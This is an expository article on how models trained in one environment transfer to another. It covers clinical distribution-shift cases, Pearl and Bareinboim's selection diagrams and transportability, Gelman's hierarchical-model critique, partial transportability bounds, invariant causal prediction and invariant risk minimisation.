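# How far learned knowledge transfers to a changed environment: causal structure and the limits on transfer

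## What can change between environments, and what data from one cannot show

Statistical models and machine learning systems learn from data gathered in one place and period, and people usually want to use them in another. Researchers call the setting that supplied the data the source and the setting where the system is later used the target. Each is an environment (many authors write "domain"), which is a setting, such as a hospital, a country or a year, with its own probability distribution over the same variables. The problem of transfer is to determine how much of what a system learned in the source still holds in the target, preferably before anyone relies on it there.

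A diagnostic model used at a new hospital is the standard example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, then tested it on X-rays from Indiana. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new patients from the two training institutions combined and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

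The drop occurred because a relation between the look of a hospital's images and its rate of pneumonia did not transfer. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, and a network could recognise the hospital from the image almost without error. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without examining the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. The jointly trained network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, so with 0.815 in Indiana it told patients apart about as well there as it did within either source hospital.

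Newer hospital models show the same pattern. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care and found that only 84 had tested the model at a hospital outside the development data. In those tests, the AUC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a widely used American model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at four health systems. The new version, which each site had tuned on its own past patients, had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version is also a different type of model, so local tuning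 cannot account for all of the improvement. Even after tuning, the risk score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another.

### Mechanisms, graphs and interventions

To say what differs between two hospitals, one needs a description of how their data arise. The usual one is the structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define by four parts: the observed variables, some background variables that factors outside the model determine, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one function for each observed variable. The function computes the variable from its direct causes and its share of the background. Together with the background noise it gives the variable's mechanism, P(variable | its direct causes). Drawing an arrow from each direct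 cause to its effect produces the causal graph, which has no cycles. If the background variables are independent of one another, the distribution of all the data is the product of the mechanisms:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest kind, written do(X = x), discards the mechanism of X and sets X to the value x.

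An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much survival rates observed under physicians' choices can differ from the rates when treatment is ordered for everyone. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only resistant patients can develop a certain symptom. Physicians give a drug to 90% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if an official orders the drug for everyone, 25% survive, and if nobody gets it, 40% do. The drug kills patients without resistance, and it looked effective because physicians mostly gave it to people who were going to survive. A hospital that adopts the official's rule is a new environment in which only the prescribing mechanism has changed, but the 74% survival rate no longer holds there.

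### Which mechanism changed

A predictor uses inputs X to predict an outcome Y. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. In label shift, the distribution of the outcome, P(Y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X | Y), stays the same. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes.

These definitions overlap because they describe distributions without specifying what produced them. Suppose that a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of other patients at every hospital. At Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2%, a patient with the shadow has pneumonia with probability 0.342 × 0.8 / (0.342 × 0.8 + 0.658 × 0.1), or about 81%. At Indiana's rate of 1.0%, the same calculation gives about 7%. This is label shift, because P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, but it is also concept shift,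 because P(Y | X) changes.

It helps to identify which mechanism changed, which requires knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) propose a practical test, which is to ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A biopsy result for a skin lesion would stay the same, so the disease causes the image, and the image is an anti-causal feature, meaning an effect of the thing to be predicted. A dermatologist's label of "suspicious" could change because it is based on the image, so in that case the image causes the label. The test does not always give a clear answer, since a radiology report, for example, may be based on blood tests as well as the scan.

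Once the direction is known, each shift is a change to one mechanism. Castro and colleagues distinguish five in medical imaging:

| Shift | Arrow | Mechanism that changes | What correction takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (roughly covariate shift) | image → label | who the patients are | often nothing, if the source data cover the kinds of patient in the target |
| Annotation (concept shift) | image → label | how annotators assign labels | fresh labels |
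| Prevalence (label shift) | disease → image | how common the disease is | the new rate, and Bayes' rule |
| Manifestation | disease → image | how the disease alters the anatomy | strong assumptions about the change |
| Acquisition | either | how the scanner turns anatomy into an image | harmonising the images |

When a model is moved from one hospital to another, several of these changes occur together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* uses the same list to explain why models from Duke University performed worse elsewhere. The test cases were malignant in 36 of 78 cases at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a commercial dataset. The patients' ages also differed.

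A model may transfer poorly even under covariate shift, the easy case in the table. The true P(Y | X) is the same in both places, but a model trained on finite data only approximates it, most accurately where the source had many cases. If most of the target's patients have values of X that were rare in the source, the approximation may be poor for them.

### The assumption of independent mechanisms

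In the table, each mechanism can change on its own. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, explicitly assume this for a cause C and its effect E. They assume that P(E | C) contains no information about P(C), and that a change in one is no reason to believe the other changes too. Their example is splicing, in which a cell cuts and rejoins its genetic transcripts. The splicing machinery may be much the same across species whose genomes differ, so a model of it from one species has some chance of working in another.

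*Causal Reasoning Meets Visual Representation Learning* (2022) separates the assumption into two parts: intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. Reusing old knowledge in a new environment depends on the first part. A further hypothesis, which *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) calls sparse mechanism shift, is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. If so, most of what a system learned about the separate mechanisms still applies in the new environment.

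The distribution of a cause can change without changing the distribution of the effect given the cause, but the distribution of the effect and that of the cause given the effect usually change together. In the pneumonia calculation, a change in the disease rate changed both how often shadows appeared and how likely a shadow was to mean pneumonia. In an anti-causal problem like this one, where the outcome Y causes the inputs X, P(X) could change while P(Y | X) stayed the same only if the disease rate and the appearance of the disease changed together in just the right proportion. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021), which applies these ideas to language tasks, therefore predicts that methods built for covariate shift will work when the inputs cause the outcome, but not necessarily when the outcome causes the inputs. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) notes that covariate shift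 is itself an untestable causal assumption, although people often treat it as neutral.

This assumption about the world can be false. It is most likely to hold for physical and biological processes, and likely to fail where people are part of the mechanism. For example, a radiologist who has seen forty cases of pneumonia this week may be quicker to label a faint shadow as pneumonia than a colleague who has seen none, so the labelling rule changes with the disease rate.

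### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that independence does hold, and that the source data are unlimited. A small example shows what is still missing.

Suppose X is a fair coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y matches it 80% of the time. Two worlds fit this description. In one, X causes Y through a noisy process that copies X with an error one time in five. In the other, Y is the fair coin flip and causes X through the same kind of process. Both worlds produce the same distribution of data, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occurring 40% of the time, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) each occurring 10% of the time.

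Now someone installs a device that reverses X, turning each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0. This intervention changes only the mechanism of X. A predictor based on the source data takes the reversed X as input and predicts that Y has the same value.

- If X causes Y, the copying process takes the reversed X as its input, and Y still agrees with it 80% of the time. The prediction is right 80% of the time.
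- If Y causes X, then Y was fixed before the device acted. X would have matched Y 80% of the time, and after the reversal it matches 20% of the time. The prediction is right 20% of the time, and the opposite prediction would be right 80% of the time.

A million more observations from the source would not help one choose between these predictions. Hedging does not help either. The accuracies of any rule for guessing Y from X, even a randomised one, add up to 100% across the two worlds, because every gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The best guaranteed accuracy across both is therefore 50%, which one can get by ignoring X. Unlabelled data from the target do not help, because X is still a fair coin in both worlds, even when it is reversed.

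A few labelled cases from the target, however, are enough to settle the question. Each pair in which X and Y agree favours the world where X causes Y by a factor of four, and each disagreement favours the other world by the same factor. Ten pairs with eight agreements give odds of 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1. An experiment in the source that set X by hand and then recorded Y would also settle it, as would reliable knowledge of which variable comes first in time.

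Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models of a treatment and recovery in which the two variables look like independent coin flips in observational data. In one model the treatment does nothing. In the other, giving it to everyone raises recovery from 50% to 75%, but this effect does not show up in observational data because the patients it would help never receive it. They also prove that for every causal model there is another with the same observational data but different responses to some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion in another formalism, and *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that in one constructed family of models, the information missing from even infinite observational data grows with the square of the system's size.

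Data from several environments rule out some explanations but can still leave more than one. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) ask whether hospital records can establish shared biology, meaning that a patient's true physical state affects the outcome in the same way at every hospital. One check is whether patients with the same summary of their records fare equally well at every hospital. This check can fail even when the biology is shared, because if the summary is incomplete, patients with the same summary are more likely to be sick at a hospital that treats sicker patients. In a worked example, this alone produces a gap of 9.6 percentage points. For any such model with shared biology, there is a model without it that produces the same records. Passing the check doesn't establish shared biology either. Better measurement can establish it.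 For instance, it is enough that every hospital uses the same assay and that the assay captures exactly the part of the patient's state that affects the outcome.

### What each view adds to the data

Castro and colleagues write that, with no assumption about how the environments differ, "any form of learning from the training set is arguably pointless". The two-worlds example supports this. Every guarantee of transfer therefore needs something beyond the source data, and the six views in the following sections differ over what to add.

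- The view that a causal graph decides what can be transferred adds the graph itself, with marks on the mechanisms that may differ between source and target (a selection diagram).
- Those who look for stable relations by comparing environments need several sources, and assume that a relation which held across all of them will hold in the target as well.
- A limit on the size of the change is what the third view adds, in exchange for a bound on the worst error within that limit.
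- The fourth view starts from how close the source and target distributions are, or how much information they share, and its assumption is that the two are close or linked in some stated way; impossibility theorems cover the cases where they are not.
- The fifth reasons backwards from success: it assumes an agent, a system that chooses actions, that performs nearly as well as possible under a wide range of interventions, and concludes by a theorem that the agent must have learned a causal model.
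- The last view relies on varied data and all available features, and so assumes that the training data already contain the kinds of variation that the target will bring. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* reports a result of the sort that encourages it: the model did worse on data from an Amsterdam hospital, and training on pooled cohorts made it more robust.

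## The view that a causal graph decides what can be transferred

In the early 2010s Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Elias Bareinboim, then his doctoral student, worked out when the result of an experiment in one population also holds in another. In their basic problem, researchers have run an experiment in one population, the source, but have only observational data, such as hospital records, from the other, the target. They want to know what would happen if everyone in the target received the treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim call the answer transportable if the data and the stated causal assumptions determine it uniquely.

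Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complain in *External Validity* that earlier writers on generalisation mostly listed threats, or ways a result might fail elsewhere. They set out to state the assumptions that would justify transferring a result. They thought such statements were rare because explicit assumptions attract criticism, so researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

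### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim express these assumptions in a selection diagram. This is the causal graph that the source and target share, with an S node pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between them. A variable without an S node is assumed to have the same mechanism in both. Someone who knows nothing about how the source and target relate must add an S node to every variable, and then the source experiment is useless.

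Moving from source to target means changing the value of S, so a result carries over if the outcome does not depend on S once the right variables are held fixed. To check this, one traces the paths between S and the outcome, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and sees whether each is blocked. Fixing B blocks a path that contains A → B → C or A ← B → C. Where two arrows meet, as in A → B ← C, the path is blocked unless one fixes B or an effect of B. For example, fires and burglaries may be unrelated, but if either can set off an alarm and the alarm is ringing, learning that there was no burglary makes a fire more likely.

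The separation condition is as follows. Delete the arrows into the treatment X, since the experimenter now sets it. If fixing X and some measured variables Z blocks every path from the S nodes to the outcome Y, then the effect of the treatment at each level of Z is the same in both places. Writing Pₛ for probabilities in the source and Pₜ for those in the target:

Pₜ(y | do(x), z) = Pₛ(y | do(x), z)

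Pearl and Bareinboim call such a Z "S-admissible". Differences in who receives treatment do not matter, because intervening on X removes the arrow from an S node that points only to X. Even if physicians at two hospitals had opposite habits in prescribing the same drug, an experiment at one would still be informative about the other.

### Age, a proxy for age, and a biomarker

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the theory with an experiment in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York. In their first example New Yorkers are older, and age affects both who seeks treatment and who recovers. The S node points to age and to nothing else. Let z stand for age. Averaging over age groups in New York gives

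Pₜ(y | do(x)) = Σ_z Pₜ(y | do(x), z) × Pₜ(z | do(x))

Treatment does not change anyone's age, so the last term is simply Pₜ(z). Age is S-admissible, so the effect within each age group can come from the Los Angeles experiment:

Pₜ(y | do(x)) = Σ_z Pₛ(y | do(x), z) × Pₜ(z)

Suppose 80% of young patients and 40% of old patients recover under treatment, and Los Angeles is 75% young while New York is 25% young. The recovery rate under treatment is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70 in Los Angeles and 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50 in New York. Demographers have reweighted figures this way for about a century, and the selection diagram adds the conditions under which the reweighting is correct.

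Now suppose that nobody recorded age, and that researchers recorded language proficiency instead. Proficiency depends on age but affects neither treatment nor recovery. Both cities are 75% young, but New Yorkers become proficient earlier, so the S node points to proficiency. The only path from S to recovery is S → proficiency ← age → recovery. Two arrows meet at proficiency, so the path stays blocked as long as one leaves proficiency alone, and the Los Angeles figure needs no adjustment:

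Pₜ(y | do(x)) = Pₛ(y | do(x))

Adjusting for proficiency would introduce an error. Suppose every old person is proficient in both cities, as are a third of the young in Los Angeles and two thirds in New York. In Los Angeles, half of all patients are proficient, and 60% of those recover, compared with 80% of the others. In New York, 75% are proficient. Reweighting the Los Angeles rates by the New York proportions predicts a recovery rate of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65, but the true rate is still 0.70. The prediction is wrong because it assumes that proficient patients recover at the same rate in both cities. A larger share of them are young in New York, where 67% of them recover.

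This result depends on the two cities having the same age distribution. If New York were 25% young, and people became proficient at the same ages in both cities, the S node would point to age, which nobody measured. Using the Los Angeles figure unchanged would then give 0.70, and reweighting it by proficiency would give 0.63, but the true rate would be 0.50.

The last example concerns a variable that the treatment changes. A drug lowers cholesterol, and cholesterol affects heart disease, though the drug may also affect heart disease directly. The two populations differ in how strongly cholesterol responds to the drug, so the S node points to cholesterol, now called z. One again begins by averaging over z:

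Pₜ(y | do(x)) = Σ_z Pₜ(y | do(x), z) × Pₜ(z | do(x))

Fixing cholesterol blocks the path from S to heart disease, so the first term can come from the source experiment. The second term has to come from the target, where there is no experiment. But if no hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol, the cholesterol of people who happen to take it shows what the drug does, and Pₜ(z | do(x)) equals Pₜ(z | x):

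Pₜ(y | do(x)) = Σ_z Pₛ(y | do(x), z) × Pₜ(z | x)

Suppose that in the trial 80% of people on the drug reached low cholesterol, and that 90% of those stayed healthy, compared with 50% of the rest, so that 82% stayed healthy overall. If records from the target show that only half of the people taking the drug reach low cholesterol, the predicted share who stay healthy there is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. Weighting by cholesterol levels in the whole target population, as one weights by age in the first example, would be wrong because that population includes people who do not take the drug.

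### Where the graph comes from

The age and proficiency examples need different formulas, but an analyst cannot tell the two apart from data on treatment, outcome and Z. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the age diagram can produce any distribution that the proficiency diagram can. The analyst therefore has to know which diagram is right, and many statisticians doubt that anyone knows this.

This objection came up in 2012 in the comments on *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models*, a post on the blog of Columbia University statistician Andrew Gelman. A commenter named Matt wrote, "You never know the graph." He thought that even experts could rule out only a small share of the possible graphs in a realistic problem. Bareinboim had argued that an analyst who knows nothing can connect every variable to every other and be no worse off than someone who uses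 no graph, though he conceded that such a graph is of little use for inference. Matt answered that even this graph contains a large assumption, because a graph without cycles fixes the order in which the variables can affect one another.

Matt was right about that. Bareinboim gave a better answer under Gelman's follow-up post, *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings* (2012), where he said that one can work with a whole class of graphs that imply the same independences in the data. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) studies the case where the analyst knows only which class the graph belongs to. Working with the class avoids claiming to know the exact graph, but it cannot settle every question. For the two coin-like variables discussed earlier, the class contains both X → Y and Y → X, and the answer depended on which of the two was correct.

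Placing the S nodes requires further knowledge, which Pearl and Bareinboim admit is harder to obtain than knowledge of the graph for a single population. They argue that anyone who transfers a result relies on such knowledge, and that a diagram at least shows critics what to dispute. *Note on “Generalizability of Study Results”* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2019) adds that the task is easy to underestimate. It argues that a researcher who can judge whether treated and untreated patients in one study are comparable cannot necessarily judge whether two populations are, even though the two conditions look similar when written down.

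*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists the standard theory's assumptions: the source and target have the same variables and the same graph, and the analyst knows which mechanisms may differ. The theory therefore does not cover transfer between two hospitals that record different information about their patients.

### A case with no formula

Even with the right diagram, there may be no formula. The simplest example has a treatment that affects recovery, a hidden trait that affects both, and an S node on recovery. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) construct two models of this case that match on all the available data but give different answers, which proves that nothing can be transferred.

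Their models are abstract, but a drug example can illustrate them. Half of all patients (type A) always choose to take a drug, and the other half (type B) always refuse it. Nobody can observe a patient's type. In both models, patients in the source recover only if they get the option they would not have chosen. In the first model, patients in the target recover only if they get the option they *would* have chosen. In the second, everyone in the target recovers with or without the drug.

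| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Source, patients choose | nobody recovers | nobody recovers |
| Source, everyone gets the drug | 50% recover | 50% recover |
| Target, patients choose | everyone recovers | everyone recovers |
| Target, everyone gets the drug | 50% recover | 100% recover |

Researchers can observe the first three rows, and an experiment that withholds the drug in the source also gives 50% in both models. They want to know the last row, but no amount of further data of the same kinds would reveal it.

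### What completeness means

Pearl and Bareinboim use the do-calculus to find a formula when there is one. The do-calculus is a set of three rules, published by Pearl in 1995, for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). They try to reach an expression in which every term either does not involve S, so it can come from the source experiment, or involves S but contains no do(x), so it can come from the target's observational records.

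The rules do not specify which of them to apply or in what order, and an early procedure by Pearl and Bareinboim missed some formulas that exist. Their 2013 algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists. It breaks the target quantity into factors, one for each cluster of variables linked by hidden common causes. For each factor, it checks whether the factor can be taken unchanged from the source experiment or computed from the target's records. If neither is possible, the algorithm stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible for the failure, which they call an s-hedge. They prove that whenever an s-hedge occurs, it is possible to construct a pair of models like the two above.

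The algorithm is complete, meaning that when it fails, no formula exists for that diagram and those kinds of data. The S node that causes the failure may point to a variable far from the outcome, so inspecting a large diagram by eye is unreliable. When the algorithm succeeds, the formula shows what to measure. In one of the larger examples, researchers can ignore two of the variables and need only two distributions from the target.

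The theory also covers several sources with limited experiments. *Symmetries and Causality* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which each source has its own selection diagram relative to the target and its own list of variables that people can experiment on. Pearl and Bareinboim note that combining several sources can sometimes give an answer that no single source could.

Suppose a drug affects heart disease only through cholesterol, no hidden factor affects both cholesterol and heart disease, and the target has no data yet. One source has a drug trial. Cholesterol responds to the drug there as it does in the target, but heart disease arises differently. Another source has a diet trial that set cholesterol levels directly, and it matches the target only in how heart disease arises. If the drug brings 60% of patients to low cholesterol in the drug trial, and 90% of people with low cholesterol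 and 50% of the rest stay healthy in the diet trial, the predicted share of patients given the drug in the target who stay healthy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

### Which measure of effect is stable?

"No formula" means that no formula can be derived from the arrows alone. Epidemiologists often try to transfer a result even when they know that the outcome's mechanism differs. They do this by assuming that some measure of the effect stays constant, but it is hard to decide which one. Suppose that 10% of untreated people in the source catch an infection, and a drug reduces this to 5%. In the target, 40% of untreated people catch it. If the ratio of the two risks is constant, 20% of treated people in the target will catch it. If the difference is constant, 35% will, and if the odds ratio is constant, 24% will.

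Anders Huitfeldt and co-authors concluded that selection diagrams may not help people think about how effects vary between populations. A standard diagram for this example has an S node on infection, so it can't be used to transfer the effect, even by someone with good biological reasons to expect a constant ratio. Carlos Cinelli and Pearl dispute this in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, arguing that Huitfeldt's examples rely on assumptions about the form of the outcome's mechanism, and that the results follow from the structural model once it includes those assumptions.

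In the infection example, suppose the drug completely protects half of all people because of a gene that is equally common in both places and unrelated to exposure. One can then draw exposure and the gene as separate variables, with an S node on exposure only. The drug protects half of the 40% who would have caught the infection, so the rate is 20%, and the ratio of the infection rates with and without the drug is the same in both places. But this conclusion depends on how exposure, gene and drug combine to produce an infection, which the arrows do not show. Huitfeldt is therefore right that a diagram alone leaves out something that matters, although the theory can include it, as Cinelli and Pearl say. Pearl and Bareinboim had described their 2014 results as a worst-case analysis, in which any variable might alter the effect of any other, and said that further assumptions would permit more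 transfers.

### Gelman's alternative

An S node on the outcome can rule out transfer whether the two settings differ slightly or completely. Gelman prefers to ask how much they differ. He recommends a hierarchical model, which treats the effects in different settings as related quantities that vary around a common average. The analyst estimates how much the effects vary, or guesses if there are too few settings, and this variance determines how much to pool the data.

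In a simple version, suppose the recovery rate under treatment is 0.70 in Los Angeles, and such rates typically differ between cities by about 0.10. A small trial in New York gives 0.50, with a standard error of 0.10. The model gives the two figures equal weight and estimates 0.60. If cities typically differed by only 0.02, it would estimate 0.69. Without a New York trial, the model would still estimate 0.70, with an uncertainty of at least 0.10 either way, rather than classify the transfer as impossible.

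Bareinboim asked what guarantee this method offered, and challenged its users to solve the language proficiency example with it. Gelman pointed to applied work on radon in homes, redistricting and toxicology, which he finds more convincing than toy problems. "My method provides no guarantees," he wrote. "But that's ok, there are no guarantees." He later added that if a guarantee means only that the conclusion holds when the assumptions do, Bayesian models have that too. He also objected that causal graphs focus on conditional independence, and he finds little or none of it in his own problems. This is close to saying that every mechanism differs a little from place to place. An accurate selection diagram would then have an S node on every variable, and nothing would transfer.

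Each method handles the other's best example poorly. A hierarchical model that includes language proficiency as a predictor would tend towards the wrong answer of 0.65, because its equations don't distinguish a proxy from a cause. A selection diagram cannot represent the knowledge that two cities are nearly alike. Another commenter, Fernando, suggested combining the two, which seems sensible because the diagram can show what to adjust for and the hierarchical model can handle the remaining differences.

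Gelman has come to agree with Pearl only in part. In his 2019 review, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie*, he agreed that qualitative and quantitative modelling are separate jobs, but still doubted that the do-operator makes sense in general. In *Causal inference and generalization* (2021), he again named hierarchical modelling as his general approach.

### Bounds when there is no exact answer

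Researchers working with selection diagrams have since found their own alternative to refusing an answer, which is to give a range. In the example of the two types, half of the target's patients choose to take the drug, and all of them recover. They would also recover if everyone were ordered to take it, so the unknown recovery rate under that order is at least 50%. The two models lie at the ends of the resulting range, 50% to 100%.

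Partial transportability is the general method for finding such limits. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) applies it to the effects of actions, using an algorithm that combines experiments from several sources into lower and upper bounds. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2024), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, apply it to a classifier's error in a target environment with no data. They search all models that fit both the source data and the selection diagram for the one in which the classifier does worst.

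The search can cover hidden variables of any form because, when the observed variables have finitely many values, the hidden ones matter only through the responses they produce. If X and Y are each 0 or 1, there are only four ways for Y to respond to X: it is always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X. With two values of X, that makes eight types of case, so eight probabilities describe any model of the pair. The method assigns such probabilities to every source and to the target. Each source's probabilities must reproduce its data, and any mechanism without an S node must have the same probabilities in source and target. The highest target error possible under these constraints is a tight bound, because some permitted model reaches it.

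For images and other large problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent each mechanism by a neural network and use the same network for all environments that share the mechanism. Their proof that the bound is correct assumes unlimited data and a search that finds the true maximum. A search that stops before reaching the maximum would make a classifier look safer than it is.

The same procedure can train a classifier. An algorithm called Causal Robust Optimization (CRO) finds the worst permitted target for the current classifier, generates data from it, and retrains the classifier to do as well as possible on the worst of the datasets generated so far. It repeats these steps until the worst case stops getting worse.

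They tested it on coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the task is to say whether a digit is at least five. The images are red or green, and red goes with the label "five or more" in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other. In the target, the relation between colour and label may be anything. These are the worst-case error rates:

| Classifier | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
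| Ordinary training | about 0.95 |
| Training for the worst source (group DRO) | 0.90 |
| Training for relations stable across sources (IRM) | 0.65 |
| Guessing | 0.50 |
| Trained on grey images | 0.25 |
| CRO | about 0.25 |

CRO needed three rounds. It began with a random classifier, whose worst target happened to pair green with high digits. The retrained classifier relied on that pairing, so its worst target reversed it. After training on both targets, the classifier ignored colour and used the digit's shape.

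However, using only the causes of the outcome Y can make predictions less accurate. In a simulation from the same paper, a classifier that used only the direct causes of Y was wrong 20% of the time in every environment. Another classifier used an effect of Y whose mechanism was the same in every environment, and it was wrong at most 5% of the time. A transportable representation, meaning a summary of the inputs whose relation to the outcome carries over to a new environment, can therefore include anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome.

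Jalaldoust and colleagues caution that CRO had more information than the other methods in the comparison on coloured digits. CRO received the selection diagram, which specified that only the colour mechanism could change. The other methods had only the two sources, and colour predicted the label well in both.

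## The view that stable relations can be found by comparing environments

Researchers in a second tradition try to do without the causal graph. They gather data from several environments, look for relations between inputs and outcome that are the same in all of them, and reuse those relations in the target environment. If the mechanism of an outcome Y is the same everywhere, they can rule out any relation that changes between environments and keep the rest as candidates for the mechanism.

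### Testing every set of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction. They assume that some set of inputs predicts Y with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment. In a linear causal model, the direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that nothing interferes with Y's own mechanism and no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. Nobody has to know which of the other variables changed. The procedure has three steps:

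1. Take every possible set of inputs, including the empty set, and test at some significance level, say 5%, whether the relation of Y to that set is the same in all environments. A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of its errors between environments.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the inputs that belong to every set kept.

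With probability at least 95%, every input returned is a direct cause of Y. The set of direct causes is one of the sets tested, and because it is invariant, the test rejects it at most 5% of the time. Whenever the test keeps it, every input common to all the kept sets must be a direct cause. This holds even if the test makes mistakes about the other sets, so the guarantee needs no correction for the number of sets.

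Suppose a farm's wheat yield depends on rainfall and fertiliser, which are unrelated to each other, and the amount of straw left after harvest depends on the yield. The data come from a wet region and a dry one that are otherwise alike. Rainfall, fertiliser and straw can be combined into eight sets of inputs, including the empty set. With enough data, the test rejects the four sets without rainfall, because yields differ between the regions in ways that fertiliser and straw cannot explain. It keeps the four with rainfall, including the set of rainfall and straw. The procedure returns only rainfall, the one input common to all four. It omits fertiliser, which is also a cause, because fertiliser use was the same in both regions. If data were added from a third region where farmers use more fertiliser, the procedure would return fertiliser as well.

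The result can be empty. It always is with a single environment, because there is no other distribution of Y to compare, so the empty set passes the test. It is also empty when environments differ too little, when samples are too small to reveal a difference, or when two sets that pass have no input in common. Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the empty set failed the test, but the difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene. The method then returns either the second gene or nothing, depending on whether some set without that gene also passes.

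The guarantee thus protects against naming a false cause but not against missing a true one. Rainfall alone would predict yields poorly. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each additional input doubles the number of sets, and 30 inputs give about a billion.

### Learning a representation instead

In an image, no set of pixels causes the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore look for an invariant representation, a function Φ that turns the raw input into features. Their example is a network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network learns to recognise the landscape, so it fails on cows at the beach. If 80% of cows are on grass in one country and 90% in another, the difference shows that grass is an unreliable sign of a cow.

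Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) asks for features on which one and the same classifier w is the best possible in every training environment. Writing Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

This is hard to compute, since each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself, fixes w as the number 1, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

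minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the error in environment e. If it would, the fixed classifier is not the best one for that environment, and the penalty is positive. The number λ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy.

A small example from the paper shows the penalty at work. A cause X₁ has variance s, Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance s, and an effect X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The value of s is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so ordinary training relies almost wholly on the effect. For a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ with squared error, the derivative is zero when

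s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

In one environment, a curve of values satisfies this condition. For it to hold at both s = 10 and s = 20, the bracket and b² must each be zero, so b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Of these two solutions, a = 1 has the lower training error, and it is the predictor that uses only the cause. Invariant causal prediction fails on this example because the noise in Y differs between the environments, so its test rejects even the true cause.

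If interventions can change every mechanism except the one that produces Y, the only useful invariant predictor is the one based on Y's direct causes. This predictor also has the smallest worst-case risk, which the next section covers.

### The coloured digits

The coloured digits of the last section come from the experiment in which Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRM on images. They reversed a random quarter of the labels, so that a perfect reader of digits is right 75% of the time. The match between colour and label has exceptions in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Colour is thus a better guide than shape in training and a very bad one in the test. These were the accuracies in 2019, averaged over ten runs:

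| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
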